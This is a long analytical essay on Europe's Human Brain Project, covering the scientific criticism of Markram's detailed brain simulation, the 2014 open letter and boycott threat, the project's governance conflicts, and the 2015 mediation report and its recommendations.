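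Markram's public reply was mostly about the critics. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, he said they did not want to understand the project, believed rumours and only wanted money for their next experiment. The 2015 paper makes a much better argument, that building a model is a good way to find out what is missing. For example, the team noticed that the published cell counts were too low to account for the known number of synapses, and their new count was higher. Markram later added that even a failed simulation would be informative, because it would show that the model's ingredients were not enough.

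That is true, but a failure would not show what was missing, and in a model with thousands of estimated values, many of them could be the cause. The reply is also more convincing for a small piece of rat cortex than for a human brain. Dayan objected to the project's scale, and a team can find gaps in the data without simulating billions of cells.

Destexhe defended bottom-up models against the critic Zachary Mainen, who had compared the method to rebuilding a watch, which is impossible without all the parts. Destexhe replied that physicists explain why matter is solid or liquid from the interactions of its molecules, and that neuroscientists have similarly explained decision-making and some visual illusions from the interactions of many simple model neurons. He is right that bottom-up models can work, but his examples depend on leaving out most of the detail, so they do little to support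 a method that tries to include as much as possible.

The objection most damaging to the HBP's promise of intelligent robots came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and pioneer of artificial neural networks, who said the project had no account of how such a large system would learn. The 2015 model fits his description, since it left out plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that allow a brain to learn. Its wiring was also a statistical average over many rats, so it did not reflect any one rat's experience. Markram planned to teach a later model through a virtual body, and the team offered the 2015 version as a first draft for others to extend. But teaching a model would have required rules for changing its synapses, and finding the right rules may be harder than building the circuit.

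Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist who studies decision-making, doubted that larger simulations would bring much benefit. The 2015 paper provides some evidence on this. The team built circuits ranging from about one-thirtieth to three times the standard size. Larger circuits switched from synchronised to irregular firing at a lower calcium level, but that level stopped falling at about the standard size. The largest circuits showed no new kind of activity. The team concluded that they had found the smallest piece of cortex that works properly, but the result also supports Churchland, since adding more of the same tissue beyond that size made little difference.

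Adding different tissue to a model might help more than adding more of the same kind. For instance, if the slow alternation between active and quiet periods depends on signals between regions, a model of one region will not produce it, however large the model is. So there is a reasonable case for larger models, but it depends on good data about how regions connect, which was one of the main things the team lacked.

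### Predictions built on predictions

Frégnac had a more basic worry about how the gaps were filled. Some of the data in such a model are real, some are predicted, and some are predicted from other predictions. He called the result "a conglomerate of fictive data" that may describe the model but cannot be attributed to the brain. He argued that physicists can rely on predicted values because their theories are strong enough to get the facts right, but that neuroscientists do not have such theories.

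The rat model relied on such a chain of predictions. The team predicted where two cells touch, and they used the cell types to predict how the synapse behaves. They took its strength from an average for similar connections, many of which nobody had measured either. The network behavior they reported after running the model was a prediction based on all the others.

The team replied by checking each stage against data they had not used to build it. Some checks went very well. They estimated that the real tissue would contain 184 million synapses, including those from outside the circuit, and a separate count with an electron microscope gave 182 million. However, a model can have the right total and still have many of the individual connections wrong. Other checks were weaker. For synapse strengths, the team compared the model with ten kinds of connection that they had not used in setting the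 values, and the correlation was 0.6. This is encouraging, but the 55 cell shapes alone formed 1,941 kinds of connection, so the team had tested only about one in 200.

Even a good match with experiments would not show that the model's details were needed. Frégnac pointed out that much simpler models also produce sparse firing and travelling waves like those in real cortex. He also described a review by Koch and Michael Buice, who concluded that much of the 2015 model's detail was probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions. The network's excitability depended heavily on simple formulas for how synapses release their chemical signals. A model with far simpler neurons might also have predicted the switch in the network's state that Markram and colleagues found when they changed calcium levels. They thought the switch probably happened because calcium affects excitatory and inhibitory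 synapses differently, and they acknowledged that theorists had already shown that the balance between the two can change a network's state.

The obvious way to test whether the model needed so much detail would have been to remove details one at a time and see which predictions still held. The team did switch off particular layers and cell types, which showed what each part did in the model, but this didn't test whether simple neurons could replace the detailed ones.

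### A test on a microprocessor

Even if the method had worked perfectly and produced an exact copy of a brain, neuroscientists would still have needed to work out how it worked. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods would be good enough, using a system that engineers already understand completely. It was the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game console.

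Another group had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors and the connections between them. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip exactly and run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation. They treated each game as a behaviour and each transistor as a neuron, then applied standard methods from neuroscience to see whether these would reveal how the chip works. Any student of computer engineering knows that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

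Neuroscientists often study what happens when part of a brain is damaged, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this had no effect, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. The other 385 transistors mattered for some games but not for others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that only some games needed, but a researcher who did not know the chip might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

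Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness. In a neuron, this would suggest a role in vision, but these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over areas of the chip, they found rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only a by-product of the computation. A statistical method for detecting which areas influence each other found some real links and missed others.

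The best results came from recording all the transistors at once and reducing the data to six main patterns. Two of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and this signal are important parts of the chip, but someone who knew only about them would still not know how the chip runs a program.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a brain is very different from a chip. They also simulated only the loading of the games, which limited what they could learn. Disabling transistors would probably have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as adding. Experimenters can sometimes design simple tasks for animals too, but finding one that uses only one brain function is very hard.

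Jonas and Kording had a perfect copy of the chip, unlimited data and the freedom to do any experiment, but they still could not work out how it worked with the standard methods. Frégnac cites their study as evidence that reverse engineering will not lead to an understanding of the brain. This is not quite right, because reverse engineering produced the chip's simulation, and the simulation worked. The failure came in the next step, using the simulation to understand the chip. The HBP's plan relied on the same step for the brain, which is far more complex.

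Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists first try their methods on systems like this one, where they can check the answers. They also observed that scientific fields often do well when people can measure a project's progress. The HBP could have used such a test, at little cost, to find out early whether its tools for analysing simulations could explain anything.

### Population models

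After Markram's departure, the HBP put more effort into a coarser type of model, the population model (also called a mean-field or neural mass model). Its basic unit is a small region of the brain, and its equations describe the average activity of all the neurons in that region. Researchers use brain scans to set the connections between regions, then compare the model's output with other scans or with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp.

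The Virtual Brain, the best-known software of this type, dates from 2008, before the HBP began. Destexhe explained that scans and EEG measure many neurons at once, so there would be no point in modelling each cell to explain those measurements. He added that some of these whole-brain models run on a laptop. Researchers can also use scans to fit the model to a living person, which led doctors to try it in planning epilepsy surgery. Nobody could do this with the rat method, which requires slices of brain.

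The rat model includes far more detail than anyone can check, while a population model can match the available measurements without showing which cells produced them. According to Frégnac, population models treat the differences between neurons as random variation around an average. He argued that in a real brain those differences carry information, and connections depend on the types of cell and on the network's past activity. A model that averages out these differences may predict well how a seizure spreads but be of little use for explaining a thought or a memory.

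In principle, researchers could connect the two by using detailed models to work out the equations for each region. Destexhe's approach is a compromise of this sort that starts from simplified neurons. But Frégnac judged in 2023 that the HBP had not joined cells, circuits and the whole brain in one working model, and that neuroscientists still did not know how much microscopic detail a useful simulation needs. By then the HBP's scientists had given up the original goal. In a 2023 paper on the future of the field, which Frégnac quotes, they wrote that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use".

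### Larger simulations

The Blue Brain Project continued to work at the level of cells. It published an atlas of the cells in the mouse brain in 2018 and a method for generating realistic neuron shapes in 2022. In 2019 Idan Segev, one of its leading scientists, said that the team had built a model of the whole mouse cortex but that it was too large for their supercomputers. By 2021, according to Frégnac, the project's official completion date was 2050, but it closed in December 2024.

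Its researchers also made a larger version of the rat model, with about 212,000 neurons, and put it online for anyone to use. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* describes experiments on groups of neurons that fire together in this version. The neurons still lacked most of the synapses they would have in a real brain, which had been the main problem in 2015. To compensate, the researchers fed random input into every cell and adjusted its strength until the network fired at low, irregular rates and responded realistically to whisker stimulation. This was sensible, but the realistic firing is less impressive because the team had set the input to produce it. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues published their work on the new model's physiology, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, in January 2026, more than a year after the project closed.

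Other groups have since run or planned much larger simulations. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and researchers in Japan announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons, nearly 300 times as many as the 2015 circuit, and 26 billion synapses. It covered only the cortex, which has roughly an eighth of a mouse's neurons, eleven years after Markram's target date for a complete rodent brain. At Jülich, a group led by Markus Diesmann has been preparing to simulate about 20 billion neurons, roughly as many as in the human cortex, on JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer. The group can aim for this number because its model neurons are very simple and have none of the branching shapes that Blue Brain spent years tracing.

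The Fugaku simulation was mainly an achievement in computing. It showed that a computer can run a detailed model of this size, which was in doubt when the HBP began, and it gave researchers a model to experiment on. But a faster computer does not supply the missing measurements of synapses or explain what the simulated activity means. The most convincing scientific result from this kind of detailed simulation is probably still the 2015 calcium experiment, in which researchers simulated 140,000 neurons and checked the result in slices of rat brain.

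## How the project was run, and the open letter of July 2014

Neuroscientists had argued over Markram's method for years, but they did not revolt until 2014, when the HBP's three leaders dropped a whole field of brain research from the plan for the project's main phase. The project had no agreed goal that ruled this out, and few people in it had the power to stop it.

### Who decided what

| Body | Members | Role before 2015 |
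|---|---|---|
| Executive committee | Markram, Meier and Frackowiak | Ran the project and planned its next phase |
| Board of directors | Leaders of the subprojects | Voted on plans and on how to divide the money |
| Advisory boards | Scientists from inside and outside the project, plus Markram | Gave advice |
| EPFL | Markram's university | Coordinated the grant and the administration |
| DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department | EU officials | Paid, reviewed the work and decided on renewal |

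Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the board of directors, which had the power to remove the executive committee, voted to do so on 26 February 2015. Before the revolt, though, the committee dominated the board. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*, the mediation panel of 2015 found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board, and through it the distribution of money among 112 institutions. The panel also found that Markram and several other board members had made funding decisions that benefited their own projects.

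Some of this is hard to avoid, because a consortium led by working scientists will give some of its money to their laboratories. The usual safeguard is to have people with no stake in the money check the decisions, but Markram sat on all the advisory boards he reported to. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, quoted the panel's finding that he also belonged to every body that made, carried out or managed the project's decisions.

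In July 2014 the advisory boards proposed new rules to calm the dispute, which Nature listed. The board would elect its own chair, who could not also lead a subproject. It would also elect the executive committee, for terms of no more than three years. The HBP had been running for nine months without these rules, which are ordinary for a public body.

EPFL also had a conflict of interest, because its Blue Brain Project stood to gain if the HBP spent more on simulation. Two of the three committee members, Markram and Frackowiak, were on its faculty. Frégnac pointed out this risk in 2023 but acknowledged that no other European institution with similar experience had offered to run the HBP. He was more critical of the administration, which began with 52 well-paid posts. Administration officially took up 7–8% of the budget, or €70–80 million over ten years, as much as the project planned to spend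 on theoretical neuroscience.

The Commission was in the best position to correct all this. Thomas Skordas, who headed its Flagships programme, told Nature that officials watched the projects closely and could intervene. But the Commission had set up the HBP in 2013 without insisting on the usual checks and balances, a failure that Scientific American called inexplicable. Few neuroscientists had helped to choose the project. The Commission kept the names of its 25 judges secret, saying it wanted to protect their personal and professional lives. At least one was a neuroscientist, and the rest came from other fields.

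DG CONNECT also had other reasons for funding the HBP. Christoph Ebell, who became the HBP's executive director after the revolt, told the magazine that politicians had wanted to help European industry catch up. A department with that task probably had less reason than a science funder to worry about the project losing cognitive neuroscience.

Ordinary partners had little influence on the HBP's plans, which they could affect mainly through their subproject leaders. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, doubted that all the partners had even seen the 180-page draft agreement for the next phase. Few partners seemed to know about a plan for a private, Swiss-run foundation to exploit the HBP's commercial opportunities. By contrast, the Graphene Flagship put all its subproject leaders on its executive board.

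Outsiders had even less influence. A scientist who wanted to join through a partnering project first had to win a grant from a national or private funder, then apply to the HBP's management, which had not yet defined its selection criteria. Successful applicants would presumably have to promise their data to the HBP.

### The removal of cognitive neuroscience

Theorists were the first to leave. The Bernstein and Gatsby centres withdrew before the grant began, and Alexandre Pouget, who studies brain theory at the University of Geneva, left in 2012 with several colleagues. In BBC News' *Stand-off in brain project debate*, he said that the HBP "was originally supposed to have a big theory component" and that many of them were worried about its growing focus on simulations.

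Others stayed despite their doubts. Frégnac and Laurent, who had both joined, explained that neuroscientists signed up even if they disagreed with parts of the proposal or with the promises used to sell it, because they thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again. They accepted vague goals because they trusted that the details would take shape "gradually and collectively", but they did not make sure that they would have a vote.

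The HBP's leaders began planning its next phase in January 2014, three months after the project started. In March the board of directors met in Paris to vote on the future of the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as making decisions and controlling emotions. Destexhe, who hosted the meeting, wrote that most of the HBP's neuroscientists wanted to keep the subproject, but that the three leaders forced through its removal even though nearly half the project opposed it. Seven years later he still found their reasons "obscure".

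Stanislas Dehaene, the French neuroscientist who led the subproject, withdrew from the next phase on 30 May. He told Nature that he was dismayed by the bureaucracy and the lack of "transparent democratic reviewing", and saw no need to rewrite the project only months after it had started. In June the HBP sent the Commission its new plan, which left out Dehaene's subproject and its 18 laboratories. The leaders had also ended research on monkeys and other non-human primates, and limited new experiments mainly to human brain scans and atlases. More partners withdrew, and a member of the HBP's internal scientific advisory board resigned.

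The two sides disagreed even about what had happened to the 18 laboratories. The critics wrote in their letter that the HBP had deleted them, while the HBP maintained that it had "repositioned" cognitive research outside the core project. Markram said in BBC News' *Neuroscientists attack 'off-course' human brain project*, "Those projects are still there, their leader is there." This was true of the ramp-up phase at most, since Dehaene had already pulled out of the next one. Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014), an article from a French bioethics news service, noted that cognitive research moved into partnering projects lost its claim to core funding, so the researchers would have had to find their own money.

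In its defence, the HBP argued that the platforms had to come first. Markram described the project as a "service provider", whose platforms cognitive neuroscientists could later use like anyone else. The builders of a tool need to know what its users want, even if it makes sense to finish the tool before inviting people to use it. The HBP was sending away a large group of likely users while it was still designing the platforms. By September 2015, its new management had reached the same conclusion, and told national funders in slides that the needs of research had to drive the infrastructure, "or else there will be no users" (Human Brain Project, 2015).

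### What the signatories wanted

Pouget organised the open letter with Zachary Mainen, who directed the neuroscience programme at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon and had recently left the HBP. Mainen said it took them three days to collect the first 150 signatures. They sent the letter to the Commission on 7 July 2014. (Wikipedia's article on the HBP wrongly dates it to 2015.)

*Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) called the aim of understanding the healthy and diseased brain noble and worthy of a large public investment, but argued that the HBP had become too narrow to achieve it. Many laboratories had refused to join at the start because of the project's approach, others had left during the ramp-up phase, and the June plan had removed 18 more. The signatories concluded that the HBP was "not on course". They strongly doubted that it could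 serve as the centre of European brain research, and they expected a proper review to find "substantial failures", especially in its governance, flexibility and openness.

The Commission was already due to review the ramp-up phase and the plan for the next one. The signatories wanted eminent neuroscientists with no connection to the HBP to carry out this review, openly and under their own names. They also wanted some of the reviewers to join an external steering committee throughout the next funding period, to make sure the HBP followed the review's recommendations. This was their most ambitious condition, because it would have given outside scientists a lasting say in how the project was run.

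If the review could not meet these conditions, the signatories wanted the Commission and national governments to move the HBP's money to neuroscience more broadly. They favoured grants to individual scientists for projects they designed themselves, and suggested the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, as a proven way to award them. They wrote that this would serve the HBP's original goals of "understanding brain function and its effect on society". That is no easier to test than the goal of simulating a brain. The signatories had good reasons for wanting different people to judge the project, but they did not offer a clearer definition of success.

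Finally, they pledged that if the Commission did none of this, they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge their colleagues not to either. The pledge was narrower than some news reports suggested, because it did not oblige anyone already in the core project to leave.

Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) counted 156 signatures when the letter went out on Monday and 517 by Thursday. Scientific American counted 379 on Tuesday afternoon. The total had passed 700 by 24 July, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014), which noted that the signatories included students. It was above 750 by early September and eventually passed 800. The first signatories carried the most weight, since many of them ran laboratories or whole institutes.

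### Why the boycott was a serious threat

Partnering projects were to supply half of the planned €100 million a year, so the HBP needed outside scientists' grants as well as their data. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could seriously lower the quality of the results and "leave the planned databases empty".

Critics also objected to the partnering money itself. When they complained that the HBP would take money from other neuroscience, Markram told BBC News, "It's a computing project," and said the money did not even come from neuroscience. He was right about the Commission's half, which came from a budget for information technology. But Mainen answered that the other €50 million a year would come mostly from national science budgets. The signatories said they were "particularly concerned" about tying this money to the HBP, according to a summary of the letter preserved in Time.Graphics'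 *Critical Letter of HBP Scientists* (2020).

Markram estimated at the time that Europe spent about €1 billion a year on neuroscience. By that figure, the partnering projects would have taken about 5% of the total. This would have left most of the field's funding in place, but it is a lot of money to tie to one project that many in the field did not support.

Still, the HBP had plenty of applicants. Markram told Science|Business that its competitive calls had drawn 400 proposals, of which 20, or about 5%, succeeded. He also said that the project had to work for Europe's 10,000 neuroscientists, "not just 400". Many researchers would presumably have kept applying during a boycott, although the HBP would have lost many of the best-known laboratories.

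The partnering money did prove hard to get. In September 2015 the Human Brain Project reported six partnering projects. Scientific American reported that few governments had yet committed anything, and Research Professional News reported that the mediation panel had found national agencies reluctant to take part. It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed, since the money was never secure.

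### The first replies

Markram called the criticism "premature". He saw the HBP as a new paradigm, which some scientists would always resist, and said biologists had attacked the Human Genome Project in the same way before it succeeded. He also argued that spreading the money around would achieve little. Scientists were already publishing 100,000 papers a year on the brain, and he estimated that another €50 million would add between 200 and 500. He said the field lacked a plan for combining all the data.

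This is a reasonable argument for building shared databases, and even critics such as Mainen and Dayan supported that part of the HBP. But it does not justify dropping cognitive neuroscience, or letting three people make that decision.

By this stage both sides described the HBP as a technology project, but they disagreed about whether the public had been told. In The Guardian's *Scientists threaten to boycott €1.2bn Human Brain Project* (2014), Pouget warned that Europe thought it was investing in neuroscience when the HBP was really "an IT project". In the same article, Markram defended it as an exciting computing project that had always been about technology. He partly conceded that the public had not been informed, telling the *New York Times*, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Europe's 1.6 Billion Human Brain Project Is on the Verge*, "we have failed to communicate what this project is really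 about".

His tone varied between interviews. He told Nature that complaints about transparency were "entirely groundless" and came from a minority, yet he agreed to adopt the advisory boards' new rules. Three days after the letter, he told Science|Business that the signatories included excellent scientists and had "some valid concerns". In its official reply, part of which appears in The NESS's *European Commission Human Brain Project Hubbub* (2014), the HBP said that members were "saddened" by the letter but recognised the signatories' concerns, and it invited them to talks with the project's scientists. Markram then told the BBC by email that the protest was largely Mainen's doing and that the HBP would "no longer be taking his Open Letter seriously".

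Pouget replied that one man's crusade does not attract 600 supporters. Richard Morris, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, and five colleagues who had not signed the letter wrote to *Nature* to express their dismay. They thought the leaders were treating hundreds of scientists as misguided when they should have addressed those scientists' concerns.

The other two committee members also defended the project. Frackowiak dismissed many of the complaints as "irrational sniping" on the day of the letter. About a week later, he told BBC News that the leaders were taking it extremely seriously and that a new chair would soon take over part of Markram's role. Meier told Nature that his computing groups were happy and that biologists were perhaps less used than physicists to projects of this size. He may have been right about his own groups, which had not lost a subproject. The tensions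 seem to have been confined to the neuroscience side.

The Commission thanked the signatories and referred them to the annual review in January 2015. A spokesperson said the review would take their requests into account while respecting data protection rules. But when the Commission issued its findings in early 2015, only its own officials and the HBP knew who the reviewers were, according to Scientific American.

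On 18 July Robert Madelin of DG CONNECT published the reply in which he left the HBP's scope to the project. He added that independent experts were already assessing the June plan and would report in September. Horizon 2020 Projects' *Madelin responds to Human Brain Project criticism* (2014) quoted him as expecting them to advise on the project's governance and on the balance between core and partnering projects, and therefore on how best to include cognitive neuroscientists. This is hard to reconcile with leaving the scope to the project, because the main dispute about scope was over the place of cognitive neuroscience. In BBC News' *EC 'confident' in human brain project*, Mainen said he was "cautiously optimistic", although he noticed that Madelin had made no specific commitments. By mid-September the experts had recommended bringing the neuroscientists back.

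### Did the critics just want the money?

Markram and Frackowiak both suggested that the critics wanted the HBP's money for their own research. There is some basis for this. Deccan Herald's *Brain mapping hurdles* reported that Mainen's centre gathered the signatures after the HBP cancelled a component that the centre was involved in. Markram suspected that the HBP had turned down applications from some of the signatories. If the Commission had moved the money to investigator-led grants, many of the signatories would have been well placed to win them.

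But self-interest does not explain everyone's behaviour. Pouget left in 2012, before the HBP had won the competition and two years before the cut. Dehaene, who had lost an entire subproject, did not sign. Morris and his colleagues did not sign either, but they criticised the leaders. Everyone who signed was offering to give up a possible source of grants.

Destexhe instead attributed the criticism to ego and personal conflicts with Markram, because the critics attacked the simulation and ignored the other 90% of the project. This may be true of some of what they said to journalists, but it does not fit the letter very well, since the letter does not mention Markram and is mostly about the project's narrowness and management. Destexhe himself thought that removing cognitive neuroscience had done great damage.

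How much the critics' motives matter depends on the claim. Anyone with the HBP's documents could check the complaints about who sat on which board and who had voted money to whose laboratory, and the mediation panel later confirmed the most serious ones. The leaders had a more direct financial interest in this issue than the critics, because they were helping to decide their own funding. The case for replacing the HBP with small grants was more a matter of judgement. The signatories' interest is a good reason for caution here, especially as they gave no detailed comparison of what the two kinds of funding would achieve. Some independent scientists preferred to repair the project. Colin Blakemore, a British neuroscientist who had not signed, told The Guardian that abandoning it would be unfortunate and that its plans were flexible enough for it to be "refocused and re-energised". He thought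 setting realistic goals mattered most.

### Frégnac and Laurent's proposals

On 4 September 2014 *Nature* published Frégnac and Laurent's analysis of what had gone wrong. Gilles Laurent, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, had signed the letter, but Frégnac apparently had not. The two traced the crisis mainly to "ambiguities concerning the place of neuroscience in the HBP". The public thought the project would explain how the brain works, but it was turning into an expensive effort to manage databases and design new kinds of computer.

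They were particularly angry about how the HBP had treated its neuroscientists. They said the organisers had attracted well-funded laboratories for their credibility and data, and were now edging them out. The order of events fits this account but does not show that the leaders planned it, and Frégnac himself later blamed the Commission for much of the shift towards computing.

They also wrote that the HBP's goals now looked like a costly expansion of the Blue Brain Project. This exaggerated the simulation's share of the money, if Destexhe is right that it was only about a tenth of the HBP. It was a fairer description of the remaining neuroscience, which was mainly simulations and infrastructure for processing mostly existing data.

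Frégnac and Laurent rejected the two comparisons that the HBP's leaders liked best. Markram often compared the HBP to the Human Genome Project, but that project had well-defined goals and its problems were mostly technical. Frackowiak had called the HBP "a CERN for the brain", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. But physicists at CERN share large instruments that they built to test specific hypotheses, and the HBP had no such instruments or hypotheses. CERN also has long experience of managing huge projects, and Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission had instead given nearly all the power over the HBP to one university and three scientists.

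Frégnac and Laurent saw three ways forward, all of which required an open discussion of the goals and a thorough reform of the management. The HBP could drop neuroscience, change its name and become a purely technical project, although this would throw away the work of many partners. It could split in two, with the computing teams in one organisation and a new, independent one to fund research on how the brain works. Or it could restore experimental neuroscience, with proper funding and fair rules for choosing projects. They thought this last option would be the hardest but might even win back the theorists who had left.

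Either of the first two options would have made the HBP easier to judge by leaving it with only one kind of goal. Restoring neuroscience would have given the critics back what they had lost, but the project would still have had to decide how much of its work was meant to explain the brain and how much to build computers.

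## The mediation report and the change of governance

Frégnac and Laurent had proposed three routes for the HBP, and it took the one they considered hardest. It kept neuroscience, brought back cognitive research and rebuilt its management. These changes followed a mediation that the HBP's own board started within weeks of Frégnac and Laurent's article. The mediators agreed with the critics on almost every point, and the HBP accepted all of the mediators' recommendations in March 2015. But the mediators left the project to write its own new goals.

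### Setting up the mediation

In September 2014 Philippe Gillet, a vice-president of EPFL, became president of the HBP's board of directors. The board decided to hold a mediation that month, according to Pipa and colleagues, or in October, according to the HBP's slides for national funders. The European Commission recorded that the HBP launched the mediation to deal with the neuroscientists' complaints and with improvements that the Commission's experts had requested in September, although Research Professional News credited the mediation to the Commission.

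The board chose Wolfgang Marquardt as mediator, an engineer who had become head of Forschungszentrum Jülich that July. He was an experienced science administrator, but Jülich was an HBP partner, and its supercomputing centre and brain-mapping group both stood to gain if the project moved from simulation towards shared tools. Amunts, who led the brain mapping, later became the HBP's scientific leader. There is no evidence that Jülich's interests influenced the recommendations, and critics with no link to Jülich had asked for much the same. Still, the dispute was partly about conflicts of interest, so someone from an institution with no stake would have been a safer choice.

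Marquardt chaired a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the HBP, some of them from outside the EU. Together they knew the science and had experience of running research institutes, large projects and shared facilities. Their terms of reference required a new system of governance and "a balanced scientific structure", so they could also examine the research plan.

At least one committee member, Peter Dayan, had already criticized the project, calling the simulation "radically premature" in July. But the committee also included members from the HBP, and Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reported that only two of the 27 members dissented from the 53-page final report.

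### The Commission's own review

While the mediators worked, the Commission held its scheduled review of the HBP's first year. According to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP*, 19 experts carried it out over three days in Brussels. They called the HBP "very challenging and ambitious" and expected its computing tools to change how neuroscientists work. Thierry van der Pyl, a director at DG CONNECT, then said the project had to build its platforms with proper engineering and attract many users, connect experiments on cognition more closely with modelling, and make its organisation more efficient and its public messages more concrete.

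The Commission issued the experts' written review on 3 March 2015. As Grant reported in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, the experts asked for decision-making that was "simple, fair, and transparent" and for clearer strategic goals. They also told the HBP "to avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations". The project had until June to improve.

Pouget was pleased and said the reviewers were making "the exact same points" as the critics. Gillet did not see the review as entirely negative, and the HBP called it positive in its slides, with many of the first year's goals achieved. Both accounts could be right, since the reviewers could approve of the first year's work and still want the project run differently.

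This review is easy to confuse with the mediation report because they came out about two weeks apart and both criticised the HBP for raising unrealistic expectations. Science|Business attributed the reviewers' wording to the mediators in *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015). The main difference is that the Commission's reviewers made general demands and, as Medical Xpress noted in *Human Brain Project review panel recommends reforms* (2015), left the specific steps to the mediation committee.

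### What the mediators found

The committee's bluntest findings were about Markram's power. A *Nature* editorial, which Scientific American reprinted as *Human Brain Project Needs a Rethink* (2015), quoted them at length. Markram chaired the bodies that made and carried out the project's decisions, and supervised the administrators who supported those bodies. He also appointed the management team and led the project's day-to-day running. Dayan told Scientific American that "governance of large science projects is not rocket science" and that he could not remember a project of this size being run so badly.

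The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) quotes the mediation committee's view that the HBP was "visionary" and "science-driven" but "overly ambitious" about both whole-brain simulation and benefits to health. The committee also found that the project had lost scientific credibility by raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases.

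The committee fully supported the HBP's work on neuroinformatics, the tools for organising and analysing brain data. It considered a simulation of the whole brain premature and, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), wanted the directors to break the task into smaller and better-defined computing problems. Cognitive and systems neuroscientists would help to develop the platforms and check them on concrete questions, such as how an animal finds its way around or makes decisions to reach a goal. (Systems neuroscience is the study of how groups of neurons work together.)

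These were good examples because experimenters can measure both kinds of behaviour and record from the neurons involved. Everyone can therefore see when a model of navigation makes a wrong prediction. If the HBP had organised its work around a few problems like these, it would have had several chances to test whether its methods explained anything.

The mediators also thought the HBP had been wrong to exclude research on monkeys and other non-human primates. Most detailed data on neurons come from mice, and research on other primates offers a step between the mouse brain and the human one.

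Most members of the HBP's board disliked the recommendations. They told the committee that the changes would turn their "visionary project into an average one", and that computer simulation was the HBP's "unique selling point". The board still accepted the report on 19 March. It had little choice, since the Commission had set a June deadline, the agreement for later grants was still unsigned, and hundreds of neuroscientists were threatening a boycott. Because the board accepted the changes under pressure, it might not carry them all out with enthusiasm.

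### The recommendations

Pipa and colleagues list six main scientific recommendations. In the first, the committee asked the HBP to define "a unique set of concrete and achievable long-term objectives". Prospect's *Why we shouldn't map the brain* quotes a longer version, in which the objectives also had to fit the project's timetable and "the financial resources available". The HBP was to re-evaluate its whole scientific programme to find these objectives.

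This was close to asking for success criteria, but an objective can be concrete and achievable without being a good test. For example, a project could meet its objective of opening a database by a certain date even if the database was of no use to anyone. To set a success criterion, the HBP would also have needed to state what result it expected and who would judge it.

The committee's second recommendation was that the HBP concentrate on fewer activities. The committee also wanted a set of complementary models covering different scales of the brain, and computing platforms designed and tested to support them. It asked the HBP to integrate cognitive and systems neuroscience and to spend part of its budget on open calls for outside research. It also wanted a sharper mission statement, and regarded communicating this mission honestly as a fundamental responsibility of the consortium.

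These recommendations were hard to follow all at once, because the HBP was supposed to do fewer things but also restore a field it had dropped, model the brain at more scales and make room for newcomers. The committee warned that widening goals, reduced EU funding and national agencies' reluctance to become partners were putting pressure on the project's finances. To afford the additions, the HBP would have had to cut something large, most obviously the simulation, which most of the board considered the project's main attraction.

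The warning about money proved correct. In September 2015 the HBP's slides still showed the Commission contributing €500 million, but the grants they listed came to €481 million. The HBP never received one of these grants, €100 million for October 2023 to September 2025. The other four arrived in the planned amounts, so the missing grant explains most of the shortfall in EU money.

| Recommendation | What the HBP did | When | What it did not do |
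|---|---|---|---|
| Set concrete, achievable long-term objectives | Made a research infrastructure its explicit main objective | 2015–2016 | Say how anyone would know that it had "decoded" the brain |
| Concentrate on fewer activities | Chose four brain functions, and later three research areas | 2015 and 2020 | Reduce its twelve subprojects before the last phase |
| Build complementary models and tested platforms | Opened six platforms and developed simpler models alongside detailed ones | From 2016 | Join cells, circuits and the whole brain in one working model by 2023, in Frégnac's judgement |
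| Bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience | Rebuilt the subproject around four new projects | Selected September 2015 | Persuade some leading neuroscientists to stay for the next phase |
| Hold open calls | Opened about 10% of the first core grant to competition | May to July 2015 | Open most of that grant in the same way |
| Communicate a clear mission | Presented itself mainly as an infrastructure | 2015–2016 | Stop advertising a brain simulation straight away |
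| Reform the governance | Removed the executive committee and created three new governing bodies | 2015–2016 | Replace EPFL as coordinator until about 2020 |

The HBP acted on all of the committee's recommendations, but it was slow to narrow its activities and never fully did what the committee asked for first. In 2016 it had 117 partner institutions, slightly more than the 112 it had during the mediation. Pipa and colleagues were therefore too generous when they wrote in their official assessment that the HBP "responded in full" to the recommendations.

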